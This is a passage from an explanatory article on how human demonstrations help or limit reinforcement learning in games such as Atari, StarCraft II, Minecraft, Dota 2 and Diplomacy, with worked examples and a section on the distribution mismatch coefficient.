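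A demonstration also carries more information than an attempt, because it shows what to do at every step. Patel estimates that a language model learns about one bit from each attempt in RL, even if the attempt runs to tens of thousands of tokens. A verdict of success or failure can convey at most one bit, and only when both outcomes are equally likely. At a success rate of 1%, it conveys an average of 0.08 bits.

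### How Deep Q-learning from Demonstrations works

Hester and colleagues designed their method, DQfD, for tasks such as running a data center, where engineers have records of past decisions but no accurate simulator. The learner must then train on the real system, where making millions of bad decisions early on would be unacceptable. They tested the method on Atari games, some of which are easy to explore and others very difficult.

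DQfD uses Q-learning, a form of RL that estimates the value of actions. Its neural network outputs Q(s,a), the total reward the learner can expect if it takes action a in situation s and plays well afterward. Each step of delay reduces the value of a reward by 1%. The learner usually takes the action with the highest estimated value, but one time in a hundred it acts at random.

Before the learner plays at all, it makes 750,000 training updates on the human demonstrations. Each update reduces a weighted sum of four losses:

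J = J₁ + J₁₀ + J_E + 0.00001 · J_L2

- J₁ is the squared difference between Q(s,a) and r + 0.99 · Q(s′,a′). Here r is the reward that followed the action, s′ is the next situation, and a′ is the action that looks best there. This loss makes the estimates consistent from one step to the next.
- J₁₀ makes the same kind of comparison over ten steps, so that the value of a reward spreads faster to the earlier actions that led to it.
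- J_E is a margin loss, which ranks the demonstrator's action above the others.
- J_L2 penalizes large weights, to stop the network from memorizing a small set of records.

The margin loss is the part that imitates. Hester and colleagues define it as

J_E = max over a of [Q(s,a) + l(a)] − Q(s,a_E)

where a_E is the demonstrator's action, and l(a) is 0 for that action and 0.8 for every other. Suppose the human player jumped, and the network values jumping at 1.5 and moving left at 2.0. The largest term in the brackets is 2.0 + 0.8 = 2.8, so the loss is 2.8 − 1.5 = 1.3. Training raises the value of jumping and lowers the value of moving left. The loss reaches zero when jumping leads every alternative by at least 0.8.

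During pre-training, the records contain only the human's actions, so the network's values for all other actions are guesses. J₁ uses the highest value in the next situation, which could easily belong to an action nobody tried. Without the margin loss, the network would learn from that guess, and the error in it would spread back through all the earlier steps. The margin loss keeps the guesses below the value of the action the human took.

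After pre-training, the learner starts to play and trains on a mixture of its own experience and the human records, which stay in its memory permanently. The margin loss still applies, but only to the records. DQfD also samples the records more often than uniform sampling would. In Montezuma's Revenge and Pitfall, two games with very rare rewards, it sampled them increasingly often as training went on. Hester and colleagues attribute this to the records becoming more useful as the learner reached new screens.

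In DQfD, the margin loss keeps pulling the learner toward the human's choice in the situations that the human player recorded. An experiment with DQfD therefore can't show the effect of the starting weights alone.

### What the demonstrations changed in 42 games

One person played each game between three and twelve times, producing between 5,574 and 75,472 recorded actions per game. This was about a thousandth of the experience the learner later gathered itself. Hester and colleagues compared DQfD with pure imitation and with a strong Q-learning program that had no demonstrations, averaging four runs of each. All three used the same basic network and received game scores on a logarithmic scale, so a reward of 25,000 points counted for about four times as much as one of 10.

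DQfD beat pure imitation in 39 of the 42 games. Pure imitation scored below the human player in every game, as expected from the imitation cap, and usually far below with so few recordings to learn from. DQfD beat the human's lowest recorded score in 29 games and the highest in only 14.

The table gives a selection of the scores. The three columns for the learners show each one's average over its best three million steps.

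| Game | Best human demonstration | Imitation only | RL only | DQfD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montezuma's Revenge | 34,900 | 576 | 0.1 | 4,638 |
| Private Eye | 74,456 | 43,048 | 154 | 42,457 |
| Pitfall | 47,821 | 183 | 0 | 57 |
| Hero | 99,320 | 5,903 | 22,290 | 105,929 |
| Road Runner | 20,200 | 8,795 | 51,688 | 50,200 |
| Video Pinball | 32,420 | 10,656 | 101,340 | 19,123 |

The results on Montezuma's Revenge closely fit the argument about early successes. Reinforcement learning alone scored almost nothing, and imitation alone scored a little. Combining the two scored eight times as much as imitation alone, because the demonstrations led the learner to rewards that it could then practice reaching. The combined score was still less than a seventh of the human's.

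Private Eye and Pitfall support only part of the argument. Without demonstrations, RL failed in both games, as expected. But DQfD scored slightly lower than pure imitation in Private Eye and much lower in Pitfall, so practice added nothing to what the learner had copied. RL needs a few successes to learn from, but evidently they are not always enough. Later programs made progress on such games without demonstrations, so the failures of RL alone show the limits of one exploration method in 2017.

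In most games, the demonstrations helped DQfD learn faster but did not take it to a level that the learner without them could not reach. The average delay of 83 million steps before that learner caught up does not reflect the games in which it never came close. Whether such a delay matters depends on how many steps are practical. An Atari program can run them all, but if a data center could run only a million, DQfD would be the only one of the two learners to become useful.

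After the curves cross, the learner without demonstrations could become the better one. Hester and colleagues write that it never surpassed DQfD in mean scores, but their table of best results shows it ahead in 22 of the 42 games. Both may be true, since a few very large differences can dominate an average over games. Many of the 22 leads are also tiny, such as 99.3 against 99.1 in Boxing.

Among the games, Video Pinball counts most strongly against human examples. The learner without demonstrations scored more than five times as much as DQfD and three times the human player's best score. Continuing to imitate a mediocre player might well have held DQfD back. But DQfD also differs from the other learner in its penalty on large weights and in how it samples from memory, so the demonstrations may not be the cause.

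Weak demonstrations did no such harm in Atlantis or Road Runner. In Atlantis the best human score was 22,400, and DQfD reached 920,000 while its rival reached 303,000. Road Runner is a better test, because RL programs usually become superhuman at it by exploiting a quirk of the scoring that people don't use. DQfD had its smallest set of demonstrations for this game, and none scored above 20,200. It was ahead for the first 36 million steps and then roughly level with the learner trained without demonstrations. It scored two and a half times as much as the best demonstration, so learning from a human first evidently didn't keep it from playing in a way the human hadn't.

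How the two kinds of learning were combined mattered a great deal. Hester and colleagues compared DQfD with a program that began with demonstrations in its memory but later overwrote them, and with one that kept mixing demonstrations into its training but never imitated them. Both did much worse than DQfD in Montezuma's Revenge and Q-Bert. DQfD also did worse in both games without its margin loss. The researchers conclude that a learner must keep using expert data after pre-training, and warn that adding a few demonstrations naively, such as by pre-training alone, can hurt performance.

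### Why random trial fails in StarCraft II

StarCraft II tests the argument on a much larger scale. Each player gathers resources, constructs buildings, trains an army and tries to destroy the opponent's buildings, all in real time. A game lasts about ten minutes and involves thousands of actions. Players see only what their own units can see.

Each action by AlphaStar, DeepMind's StarCraft II program, consists of several choices: what to do, which units should do it, where, and when to look at the game again. Vinyals and colleagues count about 10^26 possible combinations at each step, compared with at most 361 places to put a stone in Go. Because AlphaStar had no accurate model of what would happen next, it also did not use the search that let AlphaGo Zero test unfamiliar moves before playing them.

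A StarCraft learner gets rewards when it plays against itself, since many games end in a win for one side. But to reach a better strategy, it first has to play worse. Vinyals and colleagues give the example of a policy that has learned to fight with ground units. If it happens to build some aircraft, it spends resources on units it can't use well and loses more often, so it learns through RL to stop building them. Aircraft help only if the policy both builds them and handles them skillfully. This takes a precise sequence of decisions over thousands of steps, which random variation will practically never produce.

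Human replays contain many complete examples of players using aircraft well. A policy trained to imitate them will sometimes carry out a whole aircraft strategy well enough to win, and RL can then improve the policy.

### How AlphaStar used human games

The team collected 971,000 replays from players in the top 22% of the ranking and trained a policy to predict their actions. It then continued this training on 16,000 games won by very highly rated players. This second stage raised the policy's win rate against the Elite bot, the game's strongest regular built-in opponent, from 87% to 96%.

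RL began from the resulting weights. The human data then continued to influence training in three more ways.

The first was an anchor penalty applied throughout RL. It was proportional to the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two sets of probabilities differ and is zero only when they are identical.

The team also summarized the strategy in each replay as a build order (the first 20 buildings and units the player made) and a list of everything the player had made by the end. During RL, it often gave the learner one of these summaries and an extra reward for following it. The reward for the build order depended on the edit distance, the number of changes needed to turn the learner's sequence into the human's. Each kind of extra reward was active only a quarter of the time, and in some games the learner was free to choose its own strategy.

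Finally, human play shaped the opponents AlphaStar trained against. Its league had 12 learners, which regularly saved frozen copies of themselves as future opponents. Three were main agents, one for each of the game's races, and trained to beat every opponent. The other nine were exploiters. Some of these trained to find flaws in the current main agents, and the team reset them to the imitation-trained weights after each attempt. The rest trained to find weaknesses in the whole league and had a 25% chance of the same reset. The team never reset the main agents, but they kept facing new opponents that had recently started from human play.

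### Ratings before and after RL

AlphaStar played anonymously on Battle.net, the game's official online service, which gives players a rating similar to Elo. Its speed was limited, and it had to move a camera around the map as people do. The figures below compare the policy after imitation with the same policy after 44 days in the league.

| Race | Imitation only | After RL |
|---|---|---|
| Protoss | 3,607 | 6,275 |
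| Terran | 3,947 | 6,048 |
| Zerg | 3,544 | 5,835 |

On average, imitation took the program past 84% of ranked players, and RL then added about 2,350 rating points, taking it past 99.8%. According to the formula that predicts results on Battle.net, a player with that lead would lose fewer than one game in 10,000.

Imitation made AlphaStar a decent amateur, and RL made it one of the best few hundred players on the European server. After imitation alone, it was far weaker than the players whose games it had copied last, who were all rated above 6,200. RL raised its average rating to 6,053, roughly their level. This is a much more modest outcome than in Go, where programs that started from human games went on to beat every human. AlphaStar was still improving when training stopped, so the result doesn't show how strong it could have become. But its success isn't evidence that a learner tied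 this closely to human play can go far beyond it.

The Battle.net test also couldn't reveal the kind of blind spot later found in KataGo. Opponents didn't know they were playing AlphaStar, and Vinyals and colleagues note that they did not measure how well it would perform against someone who could play it repeatedly and look for weaknesses.

### Which uses of human data mattered

The team tested what each use of human data contributed by running an ablation, an experiment that removes parts of a system and measures how much performance drops. Each row after the second adds something to the row above it.

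| Training | Elo |
|---|---|
| RL with no human data | 149 |
| Imitation only | 936 |
| Human starting weights, then RL | 1,020 |
| With the anchor penalty as well | 1,400 |
| With human strategies as well | 1,540 |

On this scale, a bot that never acts is rated 0, the easiest built-in bot 418 and the Elite bot 603. Vinyals and colleagues use a slightly different Elo formula from the usual one, under which a 200-point lead means winning about two games in three.

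In this experiment, RL without human data produced a player worse than the easiest bot. RL that started from weights trained on human data scored 871 points higher, so the demonstrations brought a reasonable level of play within reach. But nearly all of that gain came from imitation. RL added only 84 points, which corresponds to winning between 55% and 60% of games against the policy it started from.

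Most of the benefit of RL appeared only when training kept using human data. The anchor penalty added 380 points and the human strategies another 140, together accounting for 520 of the 604 points that separate the full system from pure imitation. Hester and colleagues found much the same in Atari, where pre-training on demonstrations was not enough and the learner had to keep learning from them afterward.

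A plausible explanation is that RL forgets human strategies when there is no penalty for departing from the human-trained policy. Once a policy wins with one strategy, training does little to preserve the others it learned from people, and it will lose them as its weights change. It then responds poorly when an opponent does something different. Vinyals and colleagues say they used human data partly to keep a wide variety of strategies in play throughout training. If this explanation is right, the penalty helps because it preserves existing strategies, even though it also discourages new ones.

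The team added the parts in only one order, so the ablation doesn't show how much each would contribute in other combinations. Human strategies added 140 points with the anchor penalty already in place, and no row shows the strategies without the penalty.

### What the ablation leaves open

The experiment used only one map, one match-up (Protoss against Protoss), and a league without exploiters. RL ran for 10^10 steps, which takes a little over two days at the rate the team gives for the full system, about 50,000 steps per second. Each main agent in the full league trained for 44 days, about 19 times as long.

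This matters most for the learner without human data. Its rating of 149 after two days shows a slow start, but not where it would have been after 44 days or a year, and Vinyals and colleagues report no long run from scratch. In Go, self-play needed about a day to overtake a network that had imitated people. StarCraft is so much harder to explore that the learner might never have caught up, but the ablation was too short to tell.

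The choice of test opponents also favored human data. They included 17 agents trained to follow particular strategies chosen by the team, such as an early attack with aircraft, and 40 early members of the full league. The training of all these opponents traced back to human play. A learner from scratch faced unfamiliar styles, while the learners with human data had imitated similar ones. The team had also chosen the parts of the neural network according to how well they worked for imitation. Testing on humanlike strategies is reasonable for a program meant to play against people, but as a measure of how well a learner could play StarCraft without human help, it probably overstates the value of human data.

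The paper on mini-AlphaStar, a scaled-down reimplementation of AlphaStar, argues that such heavy use of human data discourages the learner from finding new strategies. AlphaStar's design supports this objection. The program was penalized for departing from human habits, earned extra rewards for following human build orders, and trained against opponents that kept returning to human play. An unfamiliar strategy had to win often enough to make up for the penalty.

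A remark by Vinyals and colleagues gives the objection some direct support. AlphaStar's interface allowed a few things that people can't easily do, such as selecting any set of units anywhere, but AlphaStar didn't seem to exploit them. The team attributes this to what the program had learned from humans. That suited a fair contest, but in a task where the aim is to do better than people, it would leave real advantages unused.

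However, the main agents kept changing the mix of units they built during the 44 days, despite the penalty. These changes may still have stayed within the range of human play. The team could have tested this by weakening the penalty late in training, once the program was strong, and checking whether its strategies moved away from human ones and whether it won more. None of the published ablations does this. They show that the penalty helped during the first two days, when the learner still had most to gain from human play.

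## Whether the same successes can be had without human examples

Human examples clearly helped in the hardest Atari games and in StarCraft II, but they may only have made it easier to reach results that better methods could reach without them. Researchers have since solved several hard tasks without human examples. However, they often still supplied human knowledge of the task in another form, such as simpler controls or a list of rewarded milestones.

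### Montezuma's Revenge without a demonstration

The first reward in Montezuma's Revenge is a key. To reach it, the character has to get down a ladder, a rope and a second ladder, jump over a skull and climb a third ladder. As Salimans and Chen explain, the chance of getting the key at random is the product of the chances of completing these five stages, so it is far smaller than any one of them. According to *Go-Explore* (2019), looking ahead with a classical tree search related to the one in AlphaGo Zero also scores zero, because the game has too many possible situations to search.

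Salimans and Chen avoided the problem by using a 15-minute recording of their own play, which supplied starting positions close to each reward. Their learner still trained on about 50 billion frames, or 26 years of play at the game's normal speed, which took 128 GPUs two weeks. The policy was also fragile, and its score of 74,500 fell to an average of 10,000 with "sticky actions", a standard test in which the game repeats the previous action with 25% probability at each frame. The method worked much less well on two other Atari games, Gravitar and Pitfall.

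DeepMind's Agent57 did without demonstrations by rewarding the learner for novelty. Puigdomènech Badia, Piot and colleagues (2020), in *Agent57*, gave it a total reward of

r = r_game + β · r_novelty

The novelty reward is high when the screen differs from those the learner has already seen in the current game, and higher still if such screens have been rare throughout training. The learner can therefore improve at reaching new places before it has scored any points, and it eventually reaches the place that contains the key. A learner that only sought novelty would play badly, so Agent57 trains 32 versions of its policy, with values of β from 0 to 0.3. A controller selects the versions that have recently scored best.

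Agent57 averaged 9,352 points in Montezuma's Revenge, compared with 4,753 for the benchmark human player and 4,638 for DQfD, which learned from human play. In Pitfall, Agent57 averaged 18,756 points and DQfD scored 57. Agent57 was the first program to beat the human benchmark in all 57 games of the standard Atari set, but this took 78 billion frames, or about 41 years of play.

The amount of play needed soon fell. *Human-level Atari 200x faster* (Kapturowski, Campos and colleagues, 2022) describes MEME, a successor that passed the human benchmark in all 57 games within 390 million frames, or about two and a half months of play. After a billion frames, it scored 12,437 in Montezuma's Revenge.

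### Demonstrations that the learner makes for itself

Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues (2020), in *First return, then explore*, took a different approach. They argue that learners explore badly because they forget how to get back to promising places, or take random actions on the way and never arrive. Their program, Go-Explore, repeats four steps:

1. It picks a situation from an archive of those it has reached, favoring ones it has seldom explored from.
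2. It returns there exactly, by restoring a saved state of the game.
3. It takes 100 random actions, usually repeating the last one so that the character keeps moving in one direction.
4. It adds any new situations to the archive, along with the actions that led to them. If it has found a shorter or higher-scoring route to a known situation, it replaces the old route.

To decide whether a situation is new, the program shrinks the screen to a coarse gray image and treats all screens that shrink to the same image as one place.

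This search produces a fixed list of actions, which fails as soon as anything in the game changes. Ecoffet and colleagues therefore trained a policy with a modified version of Salimans and Chen's method, using Go-Explore's best routes in place of the human recording. The policies averaged 43,791 points with sticky actions. The training method had needed the human recording for its route to the rewards, and a route found by random search also worked.

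The table compares the programs. Agent57's score here is the one that Kapturowski and colleagues give for 90 billion frames.

| Learner | Help from people | Frames of play | Score | Score with sticky actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salimans and Chen's | One 15-minute demonstration | 50 billion | 74,500 | 10,000 |
| Agent57 | No examples | 90 billion | 8,666 | – |
| MEME | No examples | 1 billion | 12,437 | 9,429 |
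| Go-Explore | No examples | 30 billion | – | 43,791 |
| Go-Explore with game features | Which features of the game matter | 20 billion | – | 1,731,645 |

Go-Explore's policies had practiced with sticky actions, so their lead over Salimans and Chen's learner doesn't show that machine-made demonstrations are better than human ones. More surprisingly, MEME did almost as well with sticky actions as Salimans and Chen's learner, without a demonstration and after a fiftieth of the practice. The demonstration made it unnecessary to invent a better exploration method, but the learner still needed a lot of practice.

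The last row shows how much a little human knowledge can add. For this version, Ecoffet and colleagues told the program to track the character's room, position, keys and level, and to treat each combination as a separate place. The resulting policies beat the human world record of 1.2 million points. People had told the program which differences between situations matter, though they had not shown it where to go. Kapturowski and colleagues object that even the coarse gray images are highly specific to Atari.

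The approach also benefits from restoring saved states, which many tasks don't allow. Ecoffet and colleagues built a version that has to play its way back to each place instead. With the game features, it averaged 97,728 points, so the approach can work without saved states. It still relies on a simulator that can run billions of frames.

The approach also worked outside Atari. A simulated robot arm had to put an object on a particular shelf and received a reward only when the object was there. A standard RL program found no reward in a billion frames. Go-Explore found successful routes in 20 million frames, and 99% of the training runs that used them produced a reliable policy. Here too, people chose what the program should keep track of, including the position of the gripper and whether it was holding the object.

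### Minecraft with human videos

In Minecraft, players explore a randomly generated world of blocks, gather materials and craft tools. To mine a diamond, a player must start by collecting logs, then make a crafting table, wooden tools, stone tools, a furnace and an iron pickaxe. This takes experienced players about 20 minutes.

The web has a huge supply of Minecraft videos, but they don't show which keys the players pressed. In *Video PreTraining (VPT)*, Baker, Akkaya and colleagues (2022) at OpenAI paid people to play while software recorded their actions. The team used 1,962 hours of these recordings to train a network to infer an action from the frames before and after it, which is much easier than predicting what a player will do next. The network then labeled about 70,000 hours of web video with actions, and the team trained a policy to imitate the players in those videos.

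The imitation-trained policy played poorly, making 0.19 crafting tables per hour compared with 5.44 for the paid players. The team then trained it with RL to obtain a diamond pickaxe within ten minutes, rewarding it for each item along the way. They also tried the same RL from random weights.

| Training before RL | What the learner achieved after RL |
|---|---|
| None | Almost no reward; never learned to collect logs reliably |
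| Imitation of all the videos | Mined iron ore and made furnaces, but couldn't smelt iron |
| The same, then imitation of videos about the early game | Iron pickaxe in over 80% of episodes, diamonds in almost 20%, diamond pickaxe in 2.5% |
| The same, but with no anchor penalty during RL | Logs, planks, sticks and crafting tables |

People given the same goal made an iron pickaxe in 57% of episodes, found diamonds in 15% and made a diamond pickaxe in 12%. The best learner matched or beat them at every step except making the diamond pickaxe.

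These runs are strong evidence that the human videos made success possible under these conditions. Baker and colleagues explain why the learner failed without the videos. Their policies used a virtual mouse and keyboard and chose an action 20 times a second. Breaking a log takes 60 attack actions in a row, even when the player is facing the tree. If a random policy attacks half the time, its chance of doing this is 1 in 2^60, or about one in a billion billion.

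The last row of the table also supports the explanation of why AlphaStar needed an anchor penalty. The policy had learned something about later skills, such as making a pickaxe, but it couldn't use them until it was good at collecting wood. Without the penalty, the policy forgot the later skills while RL improved the early ones. Baker and colleagues attribute the stalled progress to this forgetting.

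### Minecraft from scratch

Within a year, a program learned to find diamonds without any human play. *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2025; first posted as a preprint in January 2023) describes DreamerV3, which learns a world model, a network that predicts what will happen after each action. DreamerV3 trains this model on its own experience in the game. Its policy then practices on sequences of 16 predicted steps, while another network estimates the rewards that would come after those steps. This gives it a lot of practice from a small amount of real play. All ten training runs found diamonds within 100 million steps.

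The comparison with Video PreTraining looks like a clear win for learning from scratch, but the two programs had different tasks.

| | Video PreTraining | DreamerV3 |
|---|---|---|
| Human play | 70,000 hours of video, plus 1,962 hours with recorded actions | None |
| Controls | Mouse and keyboard | Ready-made crafting commands and faster block breaking |
| Rewards | Items leading to a diamond pickaxe | 12 items leading to a diamond |
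| Length of an episode | 10 minutes | Up to 30 minutes |
| RL practice | 14 billion frames | 100 million steps |
| Hardware | 720 GPUs for 9 days for the main imitation stage alone | 1 GPU for 9 days |
| Reported success | Diamonds in almost 20% of episodes | Diamonds found in every training run |

The success figures measure different things. DreamerV3's figure counts a training run as a success if the learner finds a diamond at least once in thousands of episodes, while Baker and colleagues report how often their trained policy finds one.

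The controls matter most. With a mouse and keyboard, a player has to open a menu and drag each ingredient to the right place, while DreamerV3 could craft an item with a single command. Hafner and colleagues also sped up block breaking, because a policy that chooses actions partly at random could not learn to hold a button for hundreds of steps. This was a reasonable way to focus on the planning and exploration in Minecraft, but it removed the obstacle that had stopped Baker and colleagues' learner from collecting even one log reliably. The controls now included people's knowledge of how to operate the game.

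DreamerV3's success was due partly to its learning method and not only to the easier controls. Hafner and colleagues gave three other RL programs the same task, and these got as far as an iron pickaxe but never found a diamond. Neither set of experiments tested DreamerV3 with a mouse and keyboard, so human examples may be necessary for that harder version of the task.

Both teams also used rewards based on what people know about the game. Players have worked out that wood leads to stone tools and stone tools lead to iron, and a reward at each stage signals progress to the learner. Rewarding only the diamond would have been a much harder test of learning from scratch.

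A later version of Dreamer, Dreamer 4, used human recordings again. *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (2025) describes how it learned a world model from recorded play and then practiced entirely inside that model. It found diamonds without any trials in Minecraft during training, and it used a hundredth of the data that Video PreTraining's imitation-only agent had. Recordings show the consequences of actions as well as the players' choices, and an agent can learn from those consequences without copying the players. This would be most valuable in tasks where real trials are slow or expensive.

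### Dota 2 and the open case of StarCraft II

Dota 2 shares many features that make StarCraft II hard to explore. Two teams of five fight in real time for most of an hour, and each team sees only part of the map. OpenAI Five learned the game through self-play, starting from random weights and using no human games. In April 2019 it beat OG, the reigning world champions, in two straight games.

*Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes a system that relied on people's knowledge of the game for its reward and some of its rules. The team designed the reward by hand. The learner was rewarded for winning and also earned small rewards for things like collecting gold, gaining experience and damaging enemy buildings. Programmers wrote fixed rules for a few decisions, such as which items to buy. The team also limited the game to 17 of Dota 2's more than 100 characters.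 Even with this help, training took ten months on a very large computing system.

Like a demonstration, a hand-shaped reward gives the learner early successes to build on. It specifies which results are good but not how to achieve them, so it leaves more room for unfamiliar strategies. But it can also mislead the learner. Ecoffet and colleagues give the example of a household robot that earns more reward the closer it gets to a coffee machine. The robot may walk into a dead end next to the machine and stay there, because it would have to move away to find the real route. A mistaken reward like this keeps affecting the learner throughout training, much as an anchor penalty does.

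As OpenAI Five shows, long games with hidden information evidently don't require human examples if developers can supply informative rewards and enough practice. This weakens the inference from the AlphaStar experiments that such examples are necessary, since AlphaStar's learner without human data had no rewards for intermediate progress and only about two days of practice.

No known project has succeeded at the full game of StarCraft II without human games. Two recent overviews, *A Comprehensive Review of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Video Games* (2025) and *Learning to Play* (2026), still present AlphaStar, which began with human games, as the main achievement. The lack of a success without them may reflect how few groups have the money or motivation to try, so it doesn't prove that human games are necessary.

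### Why Diplomacy is different

In Diplomacy, human games help for a reason that has little to do with finding rewards. Seven players compete for 34 supply centers on a map of Europe, and the first to own a majority wins. Each turn, they secretly write orders for their units, then reveal them all at once. All units are equally strong, so an attack on a defended province needs support from other units, which may belong to another player. *Learning to Play No-Press Diplomacy with Best Response Policy Iteration* (2020) explains that the game's design makes it impossible to win without help from others. In the "no-press" version, players cannot talk and have to show their intentions through their moves.

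Early neural-network programs for Diplomacy followed the same pattern as the first AlphaGo. Paquette, Lu and colleagues (2019), in *No Press Diplomacy*, trained a policy to imitate more than 150,000 human games and then improved it with self-play. The resulting policy beat the popular programs that relied on handwritten rules.

*No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (2021) describes DORA, which learned to play a two-player version of Diplomacy at a superhuman level without human games or shaped rewards. This version still has an enormous number of possible moves, so the result shows that exploration was not an insurmountable problem.

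The seven-player results were very different. An agent trained on human data lost by a wide margin when it played with six copies of DORA. But a single copy of DORA did no better than average when it played with six agents trained on human data.

Game theory explains why the number of players matters so much. In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, there is a strategy x* that guarantees an average result of at least v against any opponent:

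u(x*, y) ≥ v for every opposing strategy y

Here u is the average result for the player using x*, and v is the value of the game, which is a draw if the game is fair. An opponent with unusual habits cannot push u below v. A learner that finds x* through self-play therefore doesn't need to know how people play.

With seven players, there is generally no strategy with a useful guarantee of this kind, because the other six can combine against anyone. There may also be many stable ways to play, each of which works well only if the others follow it. For example, if a learner practices driving among copies of itself, they might all settle on the left. They will never crash, and more practice will make them better at driving on the left, but the learner won't discover from it that people in France drive on the right.

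Diplomacy players have similar conventions. A move near a border may look like a threat or an offer of cooperation, depending on what players are used to. More computation helps DORA master the conventions its own copies have developed, but it doesn't help it learn the ones people use.

### Using human games to predict partners

A later program combined self-play with human conventions. *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2022) builds on a method that uses an anchor penalty. In its simplest form, the method chooses the policy π that maximizes

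Σ π(a) · u(a) − λ · KL(π‖τ)

where u(a) is the estimated value of action a, τ is the human-imitating policy, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, as in AlphaStar. The best policy has a simple form:

π(a) is proportional to τ(a) · e^(u(a)/λ)

Suppose that in some position people support a neighbor 60% of the time and attack the neighbor 5%, and that the estimated value is 0.2 for supporting and 0.3 for attacking. With λ = 0.1, the program is still about four times as likely to support as to attack. With λ = 0.02, the penalty is much weaker, and the program is about twelve times as likely to attack as to support.

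The value of a move depends on what the other players do, so the program also has to predict their moves. The same formula can help, since it describes players who have human habits but also try to win. Earlier work had found that such a policy predicted human moves at least as well as pure imitation and played much better. In a 200-game tournament with 62 human participants, two versions of the new program had higher average scores than every person who played more than two games.

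In StarCraft II, the penalty mainly seemed to keep useful strategies from disappearing. In Diplomacy, it also keeps the learner's expectations close to what its partners will do. This makes the human data harder to replace, because the rules of the game don't contain information about how people behave. A learner could get that information by playing thousands of games with people, but that would be a slower way of collecting human data.

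The agent trained on human games lost heavily when it played among copies of DORA, which shows that human conventions aren't better in themselves. Programs that only ever played one another could do without human games. The human data is valuable because an agent's success depends on the people it plays with.

### What replaced human examples in each task

| Task | Human data used | Later success without it | What took its place |
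|---|---|---|---|
| Montezuma's Revenge | Recorded human play, in one case a single 15-minute demonstration | Yes, by Agent57, MEME and Go-Explore | Rewards for novelty, or an archive of places reached; up to 90 billion frames of play |
| Minecraft diamonds | 70,000 hours of video | Yes, by DreamerV3, with easier controls | A learned world model, crafting commands, faster block breaking and 12 rewarded items |
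| Dota 2 | None | OpenAI Five never used human games | Hand-shaped rewards, restricted rules and ten months of self-play |
| StarCraft II, full game | 971,000 replays | None known | – |
| Diplomacy, two players | None | DORA never used human games | Self-play |
| Diplomacy, seven players with human habits | More than 150,000 games for the first neural-network program | No; DORA was only average | Nothing so far; games with people could supply the same information |

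## What decides whether a learner can leave its human examples behind

Human examples made success attainable in some of these tasks. Researchers disagree about whether RL can change the habits a learner starts with. A small invented task shows how starting from the same human examples can make some improvements harder to find and others easier.

### Three routes to a reward

Suppose a learner chooses among four actions at each step and earns a reward only if it completes a route. People know one route, which takes 20 steps. Random play completes that route about once in 1.1 trillion tries (4^20), while an imitator that copies each human step with probability 0.9 completes it about once in 8 tries (1/0.9^20).

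If there is also a better route that takes only five steps from the start and that no human uses, random play finds it once in 4^5 = 1,024 tries. The imitator departs from the human route at the first step with probability 0.1, and a third of those departures are in the right direction. From there it has no examples to follow, so it acts at random and gets the other four steps right once in 256 tries. So it finds the better route once in 30 × 256 tries, or about 7,700. An imitator that copies with probability 0.999 needs about 770,000 tries.

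Suppose instead that the better route follows the human one for 15 steps, then branches off for five more. Random play again needs about 1.1 trillion tries. The 0.9 imitator reaches the branch about one time in five, so it needs about 37,000 tries. The table gives the average number of tries per success.

| Route | Random play | Imitator, 0.9 | Imitator, 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human route, 20 steps | 1.1 trillion | 8 | 1 |
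| Better route, 5 steps from the start | 1,024 | 7,700 | 770,000 |
| Better route that branches off after human step 15 | 1.1 trillion | 37,000 | 780,000 |

Compared with random play, the 0.9 imitator takes 7.5 times as long to find the early improvement but finds the late one about 30 million times faster. An imitator that copies more exactly almost always follows the human route and has more trouble finding either improvement. Whether a human start helps or hinders depends on where the better behavior lies and how closely the learner imitates.

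### Why success on one route makes the other rarer

These figures describe policies before RL changes them. Policy-gradient RL, the usual form, learns only from actions the policy takes. The probabilities at each step add up to 1, so when RL makes the human action more probable, the others become less probable. If RL raises the 0.9 imitator's probability of taking the human action to 0.999, its chance of finding the five-step route falls a hundredfold.

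RL can even discourage the first step of a better route. Suppose the human route gives a reward of 1 and the short, five-step route gives 2. The 0.9 imitator's average reward is about 0.12 per try. When it takes the first step of the short route, it completes the route once in 256 tries. That success exceeds the average by 1.88, but the 255 failures each fall short of it by 0.12, or about 31 in total, so on balance the updates make the first step less probable. To reverse this, the short route's reward would have to be about 32 times that of the human route, or about 256 times once the learner had mastered the human route.

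The trap depends on the policy being the only source of exploration. AlphaGo Zero's search, for example, also tries some moves to which its network gives a low probability. In the invented task, a learner could act at random for the whole of one try in ten. It would then find the five-step route at least once in about 10,000 tries, however narrowly it imitates. It could also follow the human route to a randomly chosen step and act at random from there, much as Go-Explore does from places in its archive. The 0.999 imitator would then find either better route about once in 20,000 tries. Exact copying helps here because it reliably brings the learner to the late branch.

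### The mismatch coefficient

Kakade and Langford (2002), in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning*, put this problem into a theorem. Let d\*(s) be the share of time that the best policy spends in situation s, with later steps counting for less. Let μ(s) be the probability that a training run begins in s. The distribution mismatch coefficient is

D = max over s of d\*(s) / μ(s)

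D is the largest ratio, across all situations, of the share of time the best policy spends in a situation to the share of training runs that start there. If the best policy spends 5% of its time in some situation and only one training run in 1,000 starts there, D is at least 50. *On the Convergence Rates of Policy Gradient Methods* (2022) notes that D is finite only if training can start in every situation the best policy visits. If training starts in all situations equally often, D can't exceed the number of situations.

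Suppose a learner with policy π has improved until changing its actions would bring an average gain of less than ε, where the average runs over the situations it visits. Kakade and Langford prove that

shortfall from the best policy ≤ ε/(1−γ) · max over s of d\*(s)/d_π(s) ≤ ε/(1−γ)² · D

Here d_π(s) is the share of time the learner spends in state s during training, and γ is the factor by which each step of delay reduces the value of a reward. A learner may thus be far from the best policy even when it has almost nothing left to gain in the states it usually visits, because the remaining gains are in states it rarely visits.

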